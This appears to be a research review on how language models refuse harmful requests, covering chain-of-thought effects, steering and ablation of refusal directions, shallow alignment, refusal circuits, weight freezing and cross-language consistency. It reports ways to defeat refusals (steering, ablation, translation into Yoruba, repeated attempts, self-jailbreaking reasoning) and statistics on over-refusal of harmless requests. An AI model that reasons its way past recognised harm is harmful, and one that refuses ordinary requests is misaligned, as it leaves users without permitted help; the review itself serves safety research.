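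Some of this fall is related to the format of reasoning. The distilled models nearly always begin a chain with a word of assent, even when they go on to refuse, and the Llama version also dropped noticeably on harmless prompts. Still, what comes at the start of the chain affects the outcome. Yang, Yu and colleagues trained a single artificial token to make the models safer and inserted it there. Harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 37% to 2% in the Llama model and from 49% to 5% in the Qwen model. A token trained the same way but placed before the prompt didn't reduce them. The token at the start of the chain had a larger drawback in the Qwen model, whose errors on a test of over-refusal rose from 13% to 37%.

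The drops at the start and end of the reasoning chain can both be real, since the refusal signal could recover in between as the model discusses the request. The measurements also differ, since one averages projections over all layers and the other uses only the last layer. Neither position looks like the single place where refusal fails.

### Steering with and without the chain

In ordinary chat models, steering against the refusal direction is usually enough to stop refusals. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chain of thought makes this steering less effective. They used 100 harmful requests that the distilled Llama model had refused. They steered the model away from refusal while keeping its original chain of thought, removing it, or letting the model write a new one. In the last condition, they turned the steering off and gave the model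 the chain it had written under steering.

| Steering | Chain of thought | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| None | The chain written under steering | 48% |

Steering reversed only 39% of refusals with the original chain in place, but 70% with the chain removed. Yang, Meier and colleagues conclude that the chain reinforces refusal. The last row suggests that a chain can also promote compliance, since one that leaned towards compliance preserved part of the effect even without steering. The model's own text thus carries the decision alongside the residual stream.

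However, the experiment lacks some comparisons. The model had refused all of the requests with its original chain, so almost any change to the chain could only increase compliance. An unsteered run without a chain would show how much of the 70% comes from removing the chain alone, and an unsteered run with an ordinary new chain would show how much of the 48% comes from replacing it. The results come from a single model and varied with the layer steered.

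Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests of the refusal direction suggest the same thing. Ablating that direction made all four of their models more compliant, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5–30%. A chain of thought seems to make refusal harder to remove by editing a single direction.

Yin and colleagues report an apparently opposite effect of removing reasoning. When they cut chains short and forced the model to answer, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often. The choice of requests probably explains the difference. Yang, Meier and colleagues used only requests whose original chain ended in refusal, so removing the chain removed an argument for refusing. Yin and colleagues studied models that often comply after reasoning, and the part of the chain they cut may have been leading towards compliance.

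### When the chain argues for compliance

A model's chain of thought can lead it away from refusal without any steering. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested open models that had been trained further on mathematics or code. The share of StrongREJECT requests that received harmful answers rose from under 5% before this training to 60–95% after it, by a lenient count that includes answers scoring only 2 out of 5 for harmfulness. In roughly 20–60% of these cases, depending on the model, the chain contained at least one sentence that explained the harm away, for instance by assuming a harmless purpose that the user had never mentioned.

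The models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked them directly, they classified 95–99% of the requests as unsafe. They also acknowledged the harm in more than 85% of the reasoning chains in which they explained it away.

Yong and Bach studied a 7-billion-parameter model using two directions in its activations, one for compliance and one for perceived harm. Whenever a chain of thought reached a sentence that explained the harm away, they had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer did so, then compared the two versions. Across 102 cases, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9, while the rewritten ones changed these scores by −0.2 and 0.1. Part of this difference is to be expected, because Yong and Bach picked the original sentences for playing down the harm. In a second experiment, they steered perceived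 harm back up after such a sentence and the model refused more often, which shows that the change affects the answer.

A chain of thought therefore adds a way for refusal to fail. The model can recognise the harm when it reads the request, then weaken that recognition with its own reasoning before the answer begins. It can still refuse after such reasoning. Yong and Bach found that adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data kept refusal rates above 95%, although about 37% of the resulting model's safe replies still followed reasoning that contained an excuse.

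### Harm that the model has to infer

In all these experiments the request is openly harmful, so the model can recognise the harm by the end of the prompt. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, studied harmful aims that a model can infer only by combining several parts of a text. They tested 15 models on 100 such aims and on the same aims stated outright, in texts of up to 64,000 tokens. Their safety figure is the share of replies that did not fully serve the harmful aim, so it includes failed and partial answers as well as refusals.

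With no surrounding text, the average was 100% for stated aims and 55% for inferred ones. At 64,000 tokens, the averages were 95% and 42%. The table shows the 64,000-token results for some of the models, all older than today's leading systems.

| Model | Safe replies, aim stated | Safe replies, aim inferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 52% |
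| GPT-OSS-120B | 98% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 15% |

The models could work out the aim, since otherwise they could hardly have helped with it and the safety figure would have been high. Fu and colleagues confirmed this by scattering harmless aims in the same way, which GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed correctly in 95–100% of cases. The models seem to fail at the next step, judging the result. Refusal training mostly uses requests that state their purpose, and a model can apparently combine the parts of an aim without treating the whole as a request to refuse.

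Safety training makes reasoning models safer, but they still do worse when an aim must be inferred than when it is stated. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-tuned versions of the distilled Qwen model. Both gave safe replies to every stated aim, compared with 72% for the original model. For inferred aims, they gave safe replies 82% and 55% of the time, up from 34%. Some of this improvement comes from refusing more in general, since over-refusal rose from 1.6% to 41% and 36%.

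### Does reasoning make refusal more reliable?

More reasoning helped with aims the model had to infer. In texts of 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B gave safe replies 12% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting, 40% at the middle one and 63% at the highest. Fu and colleagues also read the reasoning chains of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, in texts of 16,000 tokens. The model failed to identify the aim as harmful in 73% of all cases at the lowest setting and 13% at the highest. It recognised the harm but still complied, adding a warning, in 20% of all cases at the lowest setting and 10% at the highest. Most of the gain seems to come from recognising harmful aims more often, as far as the text of a chain can show what the model recognised.

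For requests that state their purpose, Ri and colleagues found no such benefit from reasoning. They ran each prompt 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without, and the majority outcome was the same for between 70% and 97% of prompts. Where reasoning changed the outcome, it never made a model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It made Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3 and Phi-4-Reasoning more likely to answer requests, including harmful ones, and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse them, including harmless ones.

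The two results are consistent if reasoning helps mainly when the harm still has to be worked out. An openly harmful request already gives the model the information it needs to refuse, so a chain of thought can add little, and it can lead the model to comply instead of refusing. When the harm is scattered, the chain can bring the parts together and so trigger the recognition that the prompt alone did not.

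But the improvement at higher settings comes from GPT-OSS models, and GPT-OSS-20B is the only model in Ri and colleagues' test that reasoning made generally more cautious. Some of the safer replies to inferred aims may come from that same caution. Testing the settings on scattered aims that resemble harmful ones but are harmless would separate general caution from better judgement. If reasoning improves the model's judgement, the model should refuse more of the harmful aims and still answer the harmless ones.

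## How does training make refusal depend on particular cues and components?

Safety training rewards only the words of a refusal, so a model can learn whichever method of producing them is easiest. That method may depend on a few opening words, on wording that merely tends to accompany harm, or on a small set of components.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly affects how a reply begins. They call this shallow safety alignment, where "shallow" refers to positions in the reply, not to layers of the network.

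Refusals are so formulaic that a few tokens matter a great deal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. When Qi and colleagues started base models' replies with the opening words of a refusal, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% in Llama 2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% in Gemma 7B, depending on the phrase. A base model has already learned from ordinary text how refusals continue, so safety training only needs to teach the opening.

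Qi and colleagues tested whether chat models take this shortcut by feeding harmful answers to each chat model and its base model and comparing their predictions at every token. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p and q are the probabilities the two models assign to each token. The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical, and it was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

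A reply that starts out compliant, for whatever reason, tends to stay compliant, and training may explain this in two ways. People who write training examples almost never write a reply that starts to help and then refuses, so the examples don't teach a model to change course. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

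These results come from older models, and the depth of the change depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour a safe reply over an unsafe one, with a version that does this training in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as DPO between tokens 20 and 100.

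A model with shallow refusal may still recognise harm later in its reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harm became easier to detect from the model's activations as a harmful reply went on. This happened mainly at formatting tokens inserted into the reply, and much less at the reply's own words.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute the pattern to how models learn in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They start from the premise that a base model becomes more certain of each next token once a reply is under way. They call the idealised version autoregressive consistency, meaning that the probability p of the next token in a training reply exceeds 1 − ε at every position after some point, where ε is small.

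Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log p for each token, and the resulting push on that token's logit is 1 − p. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. If a later token already has a probability of 0.95, the push is 0.05, or 19 times weaker. Lyu and colleagues prove a related limit on how strongly the late probabilities respond to changes in the weights θ:

‖∇p‖ < C√(2ε) at late positions

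Here ∇p is the gradient of the next-token probabilities with respect to θ, and C limits how strongly the weights affect the logits. The same argument applies to DPO because its gradient is built from the same terms.

This describes only the first training step. But if that step barely changes the late probabilities, they remain high and the next step barely changes them either. By repeating this argument, Lyu and colleagues show that the change at late positions stays below a chosen limit δ as long as

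learning rate × number of steps ≤ (√(ε + δ) − √ε) / (αG)

where G is the largest gradient of the training loss and α depends on how sharply the model responds to changes in its weights. For δ = 0.1, this allows about 3.4 times as much training when ε is 0.01 as when it is 0.5.

Lyu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of reply, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They say this supports a softer version of their assumption, and point out that 0.5 is high when many different wordings would work.

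Still, a token with a probability of 0.5 receives a push of 0.5, and a refusal can contain hundreds of such tokens. The theorem also limits the total amount of training, and that limit alone would keep a model close to where it started. The theory gives a good reason to expect training to affect early tokens more than late ones, but it doesn't establish that the difference should be as large as it is in practice.

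### Cues that accompany harm

The harmful requests in safety training also contain harmless material, such as ordinary tasks and polite phrases. Because a refusal follows every one of these requests, the model can learn to associate the harmless parts with refusing too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these parts refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

To isolate them, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request and leave the rest. They kept only the results that GPT-4o would answer. They then reworded these harmless requests at three levels, each less similar to the original. The table shows how often two models refused them before and after fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals and helpful replies. The Llama 3 model was an "uncensored" version that rarely refused before fine-tuning.

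| Harmless request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, rest kept | 4% | 71% | 22% | 67% |
| Lightly reworded | 3% | 71% | 17% | 66% |
| Some details dropped | 3% | 64% | 15% | 62% |
| Only the general aim kept | 2% | 45% | 3% | 32% |

Refusal falls as the wording moves away from the training requests. Llama 2 showed part of this decline before training, so the increase in refusal caused by training is more informative. In both models, that increase was about 36% smaller for the most distant rewordings than for the original triggers.

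Refusal triggers don't seem to explain all of the over-refusal. In another test, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on refusals together with about 22,000 general-purpose helpful examples, and it refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which can have little in common with the harmful requests. When they replaced the general examples with 248 harmless ones built from the triggers, refusals fell to 1% for mathematics problems and from 57% to 21% for ordinary user questions. Compliance with harmful requests rose slightly, from 0–1.4% to 2–8% on three benchmarks.

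The imperative feature in Gemma may be another cue of this kind. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) concludes that refusals don't rely on reasoning ability at all, because disabling attention heads important for reasoning left safety intact. But that experiment measured safety with probes, not actual refusals.

### What a formulaic refusal teaches

The replies in the training data matter as well as the requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided each refusal into a stock statement that declines the request and a rationale that explains what is wrong with it. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety replies. They used a language model to judge the fine-tuned models' replies to two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the range across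 each pair of sets.

| Form of the safety replies | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answered | Llama-3.1-8B, lookalikes answered | Mistral-7B, harmful answered | Mistral-7B, lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 2% | 39–41% | 0–1% | 49–55% |
| Statement only | 2–3% | 44–48% | 1–5% | 53–56% |
| Rationale, then statement | 2–4% | 54–60% | 2–3% | 60% |
| Rationale only | 2–6% | 60–71% | 4–6% | 75–77% |
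| Rationale that names the requested act | 4–5% | 72–80% | 6–8% | 83–85% |

When trained on rationales without the stock statement, both models answered far more of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and only a few more of the harmful requests. Moving the statement to the end of the training replies also helped, even though it left their wording almost unchanged. On harder tests that disguised harmful requests, the models trained on rationales alone were about as safe as those trained on both parts.

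Kim and Kim conclude that stock statements encourage a model to rely on superficial cues, and report that formulaic openings can have this effect even when they contain no refusal. The learning-dynamics account suggests this happens because, when every harmful request gets the same opening, the model only has to learn when to produce it, and any cue that predicts harm in the training data is enough. A rationale that names the requested act has to change with the request, so the model has to use more of the request's content to write it.

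### Refusal circuits before safety training

Base models already refuse some harmful requests, so training doesn't have to build refusal mechanisms from nothing. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible in base models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They gave each MLP neuron an on/off switch and used an optimiser to find a small set of neurons such that the model would refuse when all other MLP neurons were off and comply when only that set was off.

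The resulting circuits contained less than 1% of the neurons. The full base models refused 16–48% of a separate set of harmful requests. They refused 100% with only the circuits active and none with only the remaining neurons active. Switching off the circuits increased harmful answers much more than switching off random sets of neurons of the same size.

The 100% figure doesn't show that a circuit can recognise harm. The search rewarded the selected neurons for producing refusals but never for answering harmless requests, so they might refuse everything. All the attention heads also stayed on. Yu and colleagues may have found neurons that are sufficient for writing refusals, while other components help recognise harm. This would fit the weight transplants by Zong and colleagues, in which MLP weights restored most of the refusals.

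#### Many circuits, and they drift

When Yu and colleagues repeated the search from scratch on the same model, they found different circuits that produced refusals equally well. The average Jaccard overlap between circuits was 0.26, at which two circuits of equal size share about 41% of their neurons. Two random sets of this size would share less than 1%. The circuits therefore have a common core, but none of them is the model's only refusal circuit.

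They also followed a circuit through the early stages of safety training in Llama 3, starting the search at each checkpoint from the circuit found at the previous one. The overlap between circuits at consecutive checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and the overlap with the circuit from before training fell to about 0.60. The circuit therefore seems to gain and lose neurons gradually. Repeating the search on an unchanged model would show how much of this drift comes from the search itself.

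Yu and colleagues suspect that this drift can also change weights that other abilities need. They tested this by restricting safety training to the circuit they had found before training began. Averaged over four runs of supervised fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers to 5–11% of requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, compared with 13–20% when training changed a random set of neurons of the same size. General abilities hardly changed in either case, which suggests that limiting the number of neurons trained protects these abilities, regardless of which neurons are chosen.

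The restriction also seems to reduce over-refusal. Llama 3 refused 1.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest after restricted training and 18.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, after restricted training it still answered 62.0% of XSTest's harmful requests, compared with 64.5% before training and 50.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Much of the apparent improvement in over-refusal on this test therefore comes from the model having barely learned to refuse.

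### Three training methods compared

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested whether the training method changes how a model refuses. They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each safety decision, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which trains a model to make a preferred reply more likely than a rejected one. The table shows how often each model answered disguised harmful requests and refused harmless requests that looked harmful.

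| Training | Harmful answered: Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Harmless refused: Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 59.1% | 51.2% | 6.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.8% | 44.2% | 35.3% | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3% | 38.6% | 36.6% | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 3.4% | 18.8% | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning caused the most over-refusal in every model, and ORPO prevented the most harmful answers. Training with reasoning worked best on Gemma, which refused almost no harmless requests but still answered more than a third of the disguised harmful ones.

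In all three models, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO also produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. But the components involved differed between models even under the same method. After ordinary fine-tuning, the largest effect in Llama came from one attention head that worked against refusal, while in Gemma many components had similar effects and in Qwen the MLP blocks dominated. So the training method alone doesn't determine how concentrated refusal becomes.

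#### A three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a good method should keep refusal from depending on a few components, make a model safer without reducing its abilities, and let developers correct mistakes with small, targeted edits. None of the methods achieved all three.

The first and third aims conflict almost by definition, because changing one component has little effect if many contribute equally. After ordinary fine-tuning, steering a single attention head in Gemma hardly reduced harmful answers, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest the other components compensated. Steering several whole layers of the reasoning-trained Gemma reduced harmful answers by up to 18.8 percentage points.

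The effect of steering towards refusal on ability varied by model. Gemma's scores on a general knowledge test remained stable, but the fine-tuned Llama's fell from 35.5% to 0%. Refusal and knowledge may share more components in Llama, or the same amount of steering may disturb Llama more, as can happen when a vector's size isn't adjusted to the model.

The trade-off is better read as a pattern in nine trained models than as a general law. Nguyen and colleagues object to training with reasoning mainly because the longer replies take more compute to produce, and compute isn't one of the three aims. The training data also differed between methods, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of a method from the effect of its data. ORPO used about 11,000 pairs of replies, ordinary fine-tuning used 20,000 single examples, and the reasoning came from GPT-4o.

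### Topic or harmfulness in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, training could also tie refusal to particular experts. If the router sends requests to experts by topic, a refusal learned for one kind of crime might not carry over to another. The same experts could handle harmful requests on any topic if routing depends instead on whether a request is harmful.

The evidence doesn't show which is true. Kompella and Mahajan found harm-related experts in Sarvam-30B by comparing harmful prompts with matched harmless ones. The matching should have reduced the influence of topic, but these experts could still be responding to words that are common in harmful requests. A clearer test would compare harmful and harmless requests within many topics and check whether the same experts distinguish them in every topic. The answer matters for any attempt to make refusal consistent by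 training the router.

### Freezing safety-critical components

Developers often train a finished chat model further, for example on a company's own documents, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. If refusal depends on a small set of components, one obvious remedy is to freeze their weights during this training.

Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim at North Carolina State University tested this remedy in their work on the Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis. According to NC State's *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, the hypothesis holds that current models treat a request as simply safe or unsafe and decide at the start of the reply whether to answer it. A few components would be enough to make that decision. Li and Kim sorted components into those critical for safety, those critical for usefulness, those that serve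 both, and redundant ones. They report that freezing certain safety-critical components preserved refusal while the model adapted to a new task, and that using the redundant components for safety training reduced the loss of other abilities.

Earlier evidence suggests that the safety gained in training is fairly concentrated. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) transferred the activations of about 20,000 neurons, or 3–6% of the total, from preference-trained models to versions without that training. This recovered more than 90% of the safety gain, while transferring the activations of random neurons had a significantly smaller effect.

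However, freezing has not always worked. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, froze the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat that mattered most for safety and then fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions. Freezing two-thirds of the weights reduced the compliance rate from 53% to 23% with the smallest training set, but only from 94% to 89% with the largest. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights.

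The circuits in *SafeEvo* make this explanation more plausible. If a model contains many partly different sets of neurons that can each produce a refusal, it may have as many ways to lose a refusal. Even when neurons are frozen, training can change the earlier layers that supply their input. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that localised components are evidence that some refusal behaviour is modular, but not that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model.

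The findings may disagree because researchers protect different weights and train the model by different amounts afterwards. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that protecting the weights it identified as safety-critical kept the loss of safety within 1% after 1,000 rounds of fine-tuning on various tasks. Comparing all the selection methods on the same model with the same later training would show whether the newer methods find better weights or were tested under easier conditions.

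### New inputs and later training

Freezing weights can only prevent damage from later training. It doesn't help if a model already fails to refuse requests in another language or an unusual form, because those failures don't come from a change in the weights.

Suppose a model refuses a request when its scores on two cues add up to more than 3, and a harmful request scores 2 on each. If translating the request halves both scores, the total falls from 4 to 2 and the model answers. If later training raises the threshold to 5, the model answers the original request too. Freezing the weights that set the threshold would prevent the second failure but not the first.

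In real models, the two failures can also affect different stages of refusal. Harm recognition remained intact after the harmful fine-tuning that Zhao and colleagues studied, so the fine-tuning probably damaged a later stage. In Yoruba and Zulu, however, recognition itself seems to fail.

Qi and colleagues propose shallow alignment as a common cause, since they found that harmful fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions most at the first few tokens. But different mechanisms could produce the same pattern, because most refusals begin in the opening words and almost any loss of refusal will show up there.

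*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies how safety degrades and then rebounds as training continues, and finds that the rebound is stronger when the fine-tuning data is narrower. Earlier work showed that developers can quickly restore a model's safety after malicious fine-tuning, so at least some of what refusal needs probably survives the damage. But a quick recovery doesn't show that the restored model would also refuse in a language where it had never refused reliably.

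## Should a safety decision be the same on every route, and how is that tested?

Language, role, grammar and answer format can all change whether a model refuses a request. Path-invariant alignment is the aim that they shouldn't: requests with the same meaning and stakes should get the same safety decision, whatever internal route they take. For every request x and every change g that preserves its meaning and stakes,

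P(refuse | g(x)) = P(refuse | x)

Here g could be a translation or a paraphrase, and P is a probability because a model picks its words partly at random. The equation also covers harmless requests, which the model should be equally likely to answer in every form.

Published work mostly uses other names for related ideas. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* proposes context-invariant alignment, in which behaviour depends on the intent behind a request rather than its surface form. Fail-closed alignment concerns the mechanism that produces refusals, and requires a model to keep refusing when part of that mechanism fails, as a fail-closed valve shuts when it loses power.

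Equal compliance rates aren't enough to satisfy the equation, because it applies to each request separately. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests in English and 10 of the same 100 in French. If the two sets of ten don't overlap, translation changes the decision for 20 requests, which only a comparison of the two versions of each request would reveal. A model can also satisfy the equation and still be unreliable, for example by refusing every harmful request half the time in every language.

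### The same decision, or a backup?

A model has behavioural invariance if it makes the same decision on every form of a request. It has mechanistic redundancy if it still refuses after losing one of the routes that produce refusals. Two toy models show that either property can exist without the other. Model A has one refusal signal and refuses when that signal exceeds 2. Model B has two signals and refuses when either exceeds 1.5. Both models receive the same harmful request in English and in Yoruba.

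| Model | Language | Signal strength | Intact model | After losing the first signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | English | 3 | Refused | Answered |
| A | Yoruba | 3 | Refused | Answered |
| B | English | 2 and 2 | Refused | Refused |
| B | Yoruba | 1 and 1 | Answered | Answered |

Model A treats English and Yoruba alike but has no backup. Model B has a backup that works in English but not in Yoruba, where both signals are weak.

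Anyone who can send requests to a model can test it for invariance. Testing for redundancy requires removing components or directions, so outside researchers can usually do it only with open models.

### Why consistency matters

One argument for making the same safety decision on every route is fairness. If a model refuses to write scam messages in English but writes them in Yoruba, Yoruba speakers are more exposed to scams. Refusing harmless questions more often on some routes is also unfair, because people who use those routes get less help.

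The other argument concerns deliberate misuse. Someone determined to get a harmful answer can translate or rephrase the request, so the relevant figure is the highest chance of compliance among all its forms:

exposure(x) = max over g of P(comply | g(x))

If a model complies 2% of the time with nine forms of a request and 80% of the time with a tenth, its exposure is 80%, and reducing compliance with the other nine to zero would not change that.

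This argument holds only if the weakest route produces a usable answer, and many replies in low-resource languages are too muddled to help anyone. Making one model consistent also does little against a misuser who can switch to a weaker one. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. The fairness argument still applies, because people benefit from consistent treatment by the model they use even if other models are worse.

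### When the decision should change

Sometimes context should affect the decision. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) points out that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant may run on the same model but need different boundaries on politics. Path-invariant alignment permits this, since a different deployment can change the stakes. But someone has to decide which differences count. Translating a request shouldn't change the decision. A user's claim to be a doctor is a harder case because it would change the stakes if true. The model usually can't check the claim, and someone who intends misuse can make it too.

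Two Claude models handled such background information differently. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a developer's published account of a model's tests) reports how often each model refused harmless English requests with added justifications or academic framing. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of them, compared with 0.04% of ordinary harmless English requests. It tended to treat a detailed background as a possible attempt to appear legitimate. Opus 4.6 refused only 0.04% of the elaborate requests, which Anthropic attributes to the model's focus on the information requested.

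Opus 4.6's approach is closer to invariance, and it didn't make the model less safe on harmful requests reworded to sound less explicit. Opus 4.6 replied safely to 99.18% of these requests, compared with 98.40% for Sonnet 4.5. But the rewording hid the harmful intent instead of justifying it, so the test doesn't show whether an elaborate justification would persuade Opus 4.6 to comply with a harmful request.

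If a request loses its harmful meaning in translation, answering it may be correct, and a test that expects a refusal would wrongly count the answer as a failure. Native speakers can check the meaning, but local laws or circumstances may still change how harmful an answer would be. Testing with paraphrases in one language avoids most of these problems, but it can't show whether speakers of different languages get equal protection.

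### Consistent but wrong

Invariance is useful only if the decisions are also correct, since a model that refuses every request or answers every request satisfies the equation. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment* warns that training a model by penalising all differences between forms equally can close a gap by lowering performance where it was good. For example, a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests in English and 20% in Yoruba could become consistent by refusing 59% in both. English speakers would lose protection, while the average refusal rate across the two languages would stay the same.

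Over-refusal is a related risk. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Unsafe replies on three broader benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals of harmless requests in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. They weren't training for invariance, but the result shows that a model can look safe on every kind of harmful request because it refuses too much.

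To test whether a model responds to a request's intent rather than its subject, one study used pairs of requests on the same subject that differ only in intent, with 1,539 harmful requests and 1,539 harmless ones. One version of the model refused 91.88% of the harmful requests and 32.94% of the harmless ones. Adding similar pairs to its training data lowered these rates to 87.72% and 4.16%. The model lost some correct refusals but became much better at telling the two kinds of request apart, as the gap between its refusal rates grew from 59 to 84 percentage points.

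A good test of invariance therefore needs pairs of prompts that have the same meaning in different forms, which should get the same decision. It also needs pairs that are similar in form but differ in meaning, which should get different decisions. Without the second kind, a model that refuses everything would pass.

### Can filters cover the gaps?

A developer might accept an inconsistent model if a separate filter blocks the harmful requests it would answer. The filter doesn't depend on the model's internal route to refusal, so it can work where that route fails. But the filter may also be weaker in some languages. Llama-3.1-8B complies with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. If a filter blocked 90% of the requests the model would answer in English but only half of those in Yoruba, the rates would fall to 0.19% and 41.5%. Both would be lower, but the Yoruba rate would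 be 218 times the English rate instead of 44 times.

Filters also block harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that its cybersecurity filters will keep blocking some benign uses because it chose a wide safety margin. The earlier Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Filters also give little protection when anyone can download the model and run it without them.

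### What an average hides

The PolyRefuse results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much depends on the choice of summary.

| Summary of 14 languages | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| English | 1.9% |
| Median language | 5.0% |
| Mean of all languages | 13.8% |
| Worst language (Yoruba) | 82.9% |

The mean describes hardly any of the languages well. Eleven are below it, and the worst language's rate is six times the mean. Judging safety by the mean can also favor the wrong improvements. Eliminating all compliance in the ten safest languages would lower the mean by 3.2 points without helping Yoruba speakers, while halving the Yoruba rate would lower it by slightly less.

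An average that weights languages by use can hide the problem almost completely. If 99% of requests were in English and 1% in Yoruba, the average would be 2.7%.

Even the highest answer rate in any single language can understate how many requests someone could get answered by trying every language. Llama answered 82.9% of the requests in Yoruba, so that person would get answers to at least that share, and to more if Llama answered any of the remaining requests in another language.

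Worst-case figures can mislead too, because the highest of several noisy results is often high by chance. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests in all 14 languages, and an evaluator tests 20 requests in each. At least one language will show a rate of 15% or more about two times in three. PolyRefuse has 572 requests per language, so chance can't explain the Yoruba result. In smaller tests, evaluators should retest the worst result with new requests.

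#### Asking more than once

The same problem arises when a user repeats a request in the same form. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested 15 open models as agents, which can use software tools as well as write text. It ran 735 harmful requests from real conversations five times each on every model, in an isolated environment. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the models complied in about 15% of runs on average, but they complied at least once in five attempts with 28.8% of requests.

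The rates for individual models ranged from 3.6% to 44.2%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest rate, which rose to 68.3% with five attempts. If every request had the same 44.2% chance on each attempt, the five-attempt rate would have been about 95% (1 − 0.558⁵). The model must therefore refuse some requests quite reliably and answer others nearly every time, but neither the average nor the five-attempt rate shows which ones.

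Arena also found that models complied in 26.9% of runs that began with a tool call and 2.1% of those that began with text. Models may call a tool immediately when a request looks ordinary, so this doesn't prove that writing first makes a model safer. In 29.5% of cases, the model took an action before refusing, so a judge that read only the final message would have missed the action.

### How evaluators test current models

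The company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index in December 2026 that combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the score gives more weight to refusing harmful requests but also counts willingness to answer harmless ones, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything.

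The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. This makes inconsistent decisions harder to excuse, but it also leaves untested the cases where it's least clear which requests should count as the same. The combined score doesn't show which forms of a request a model fails on.

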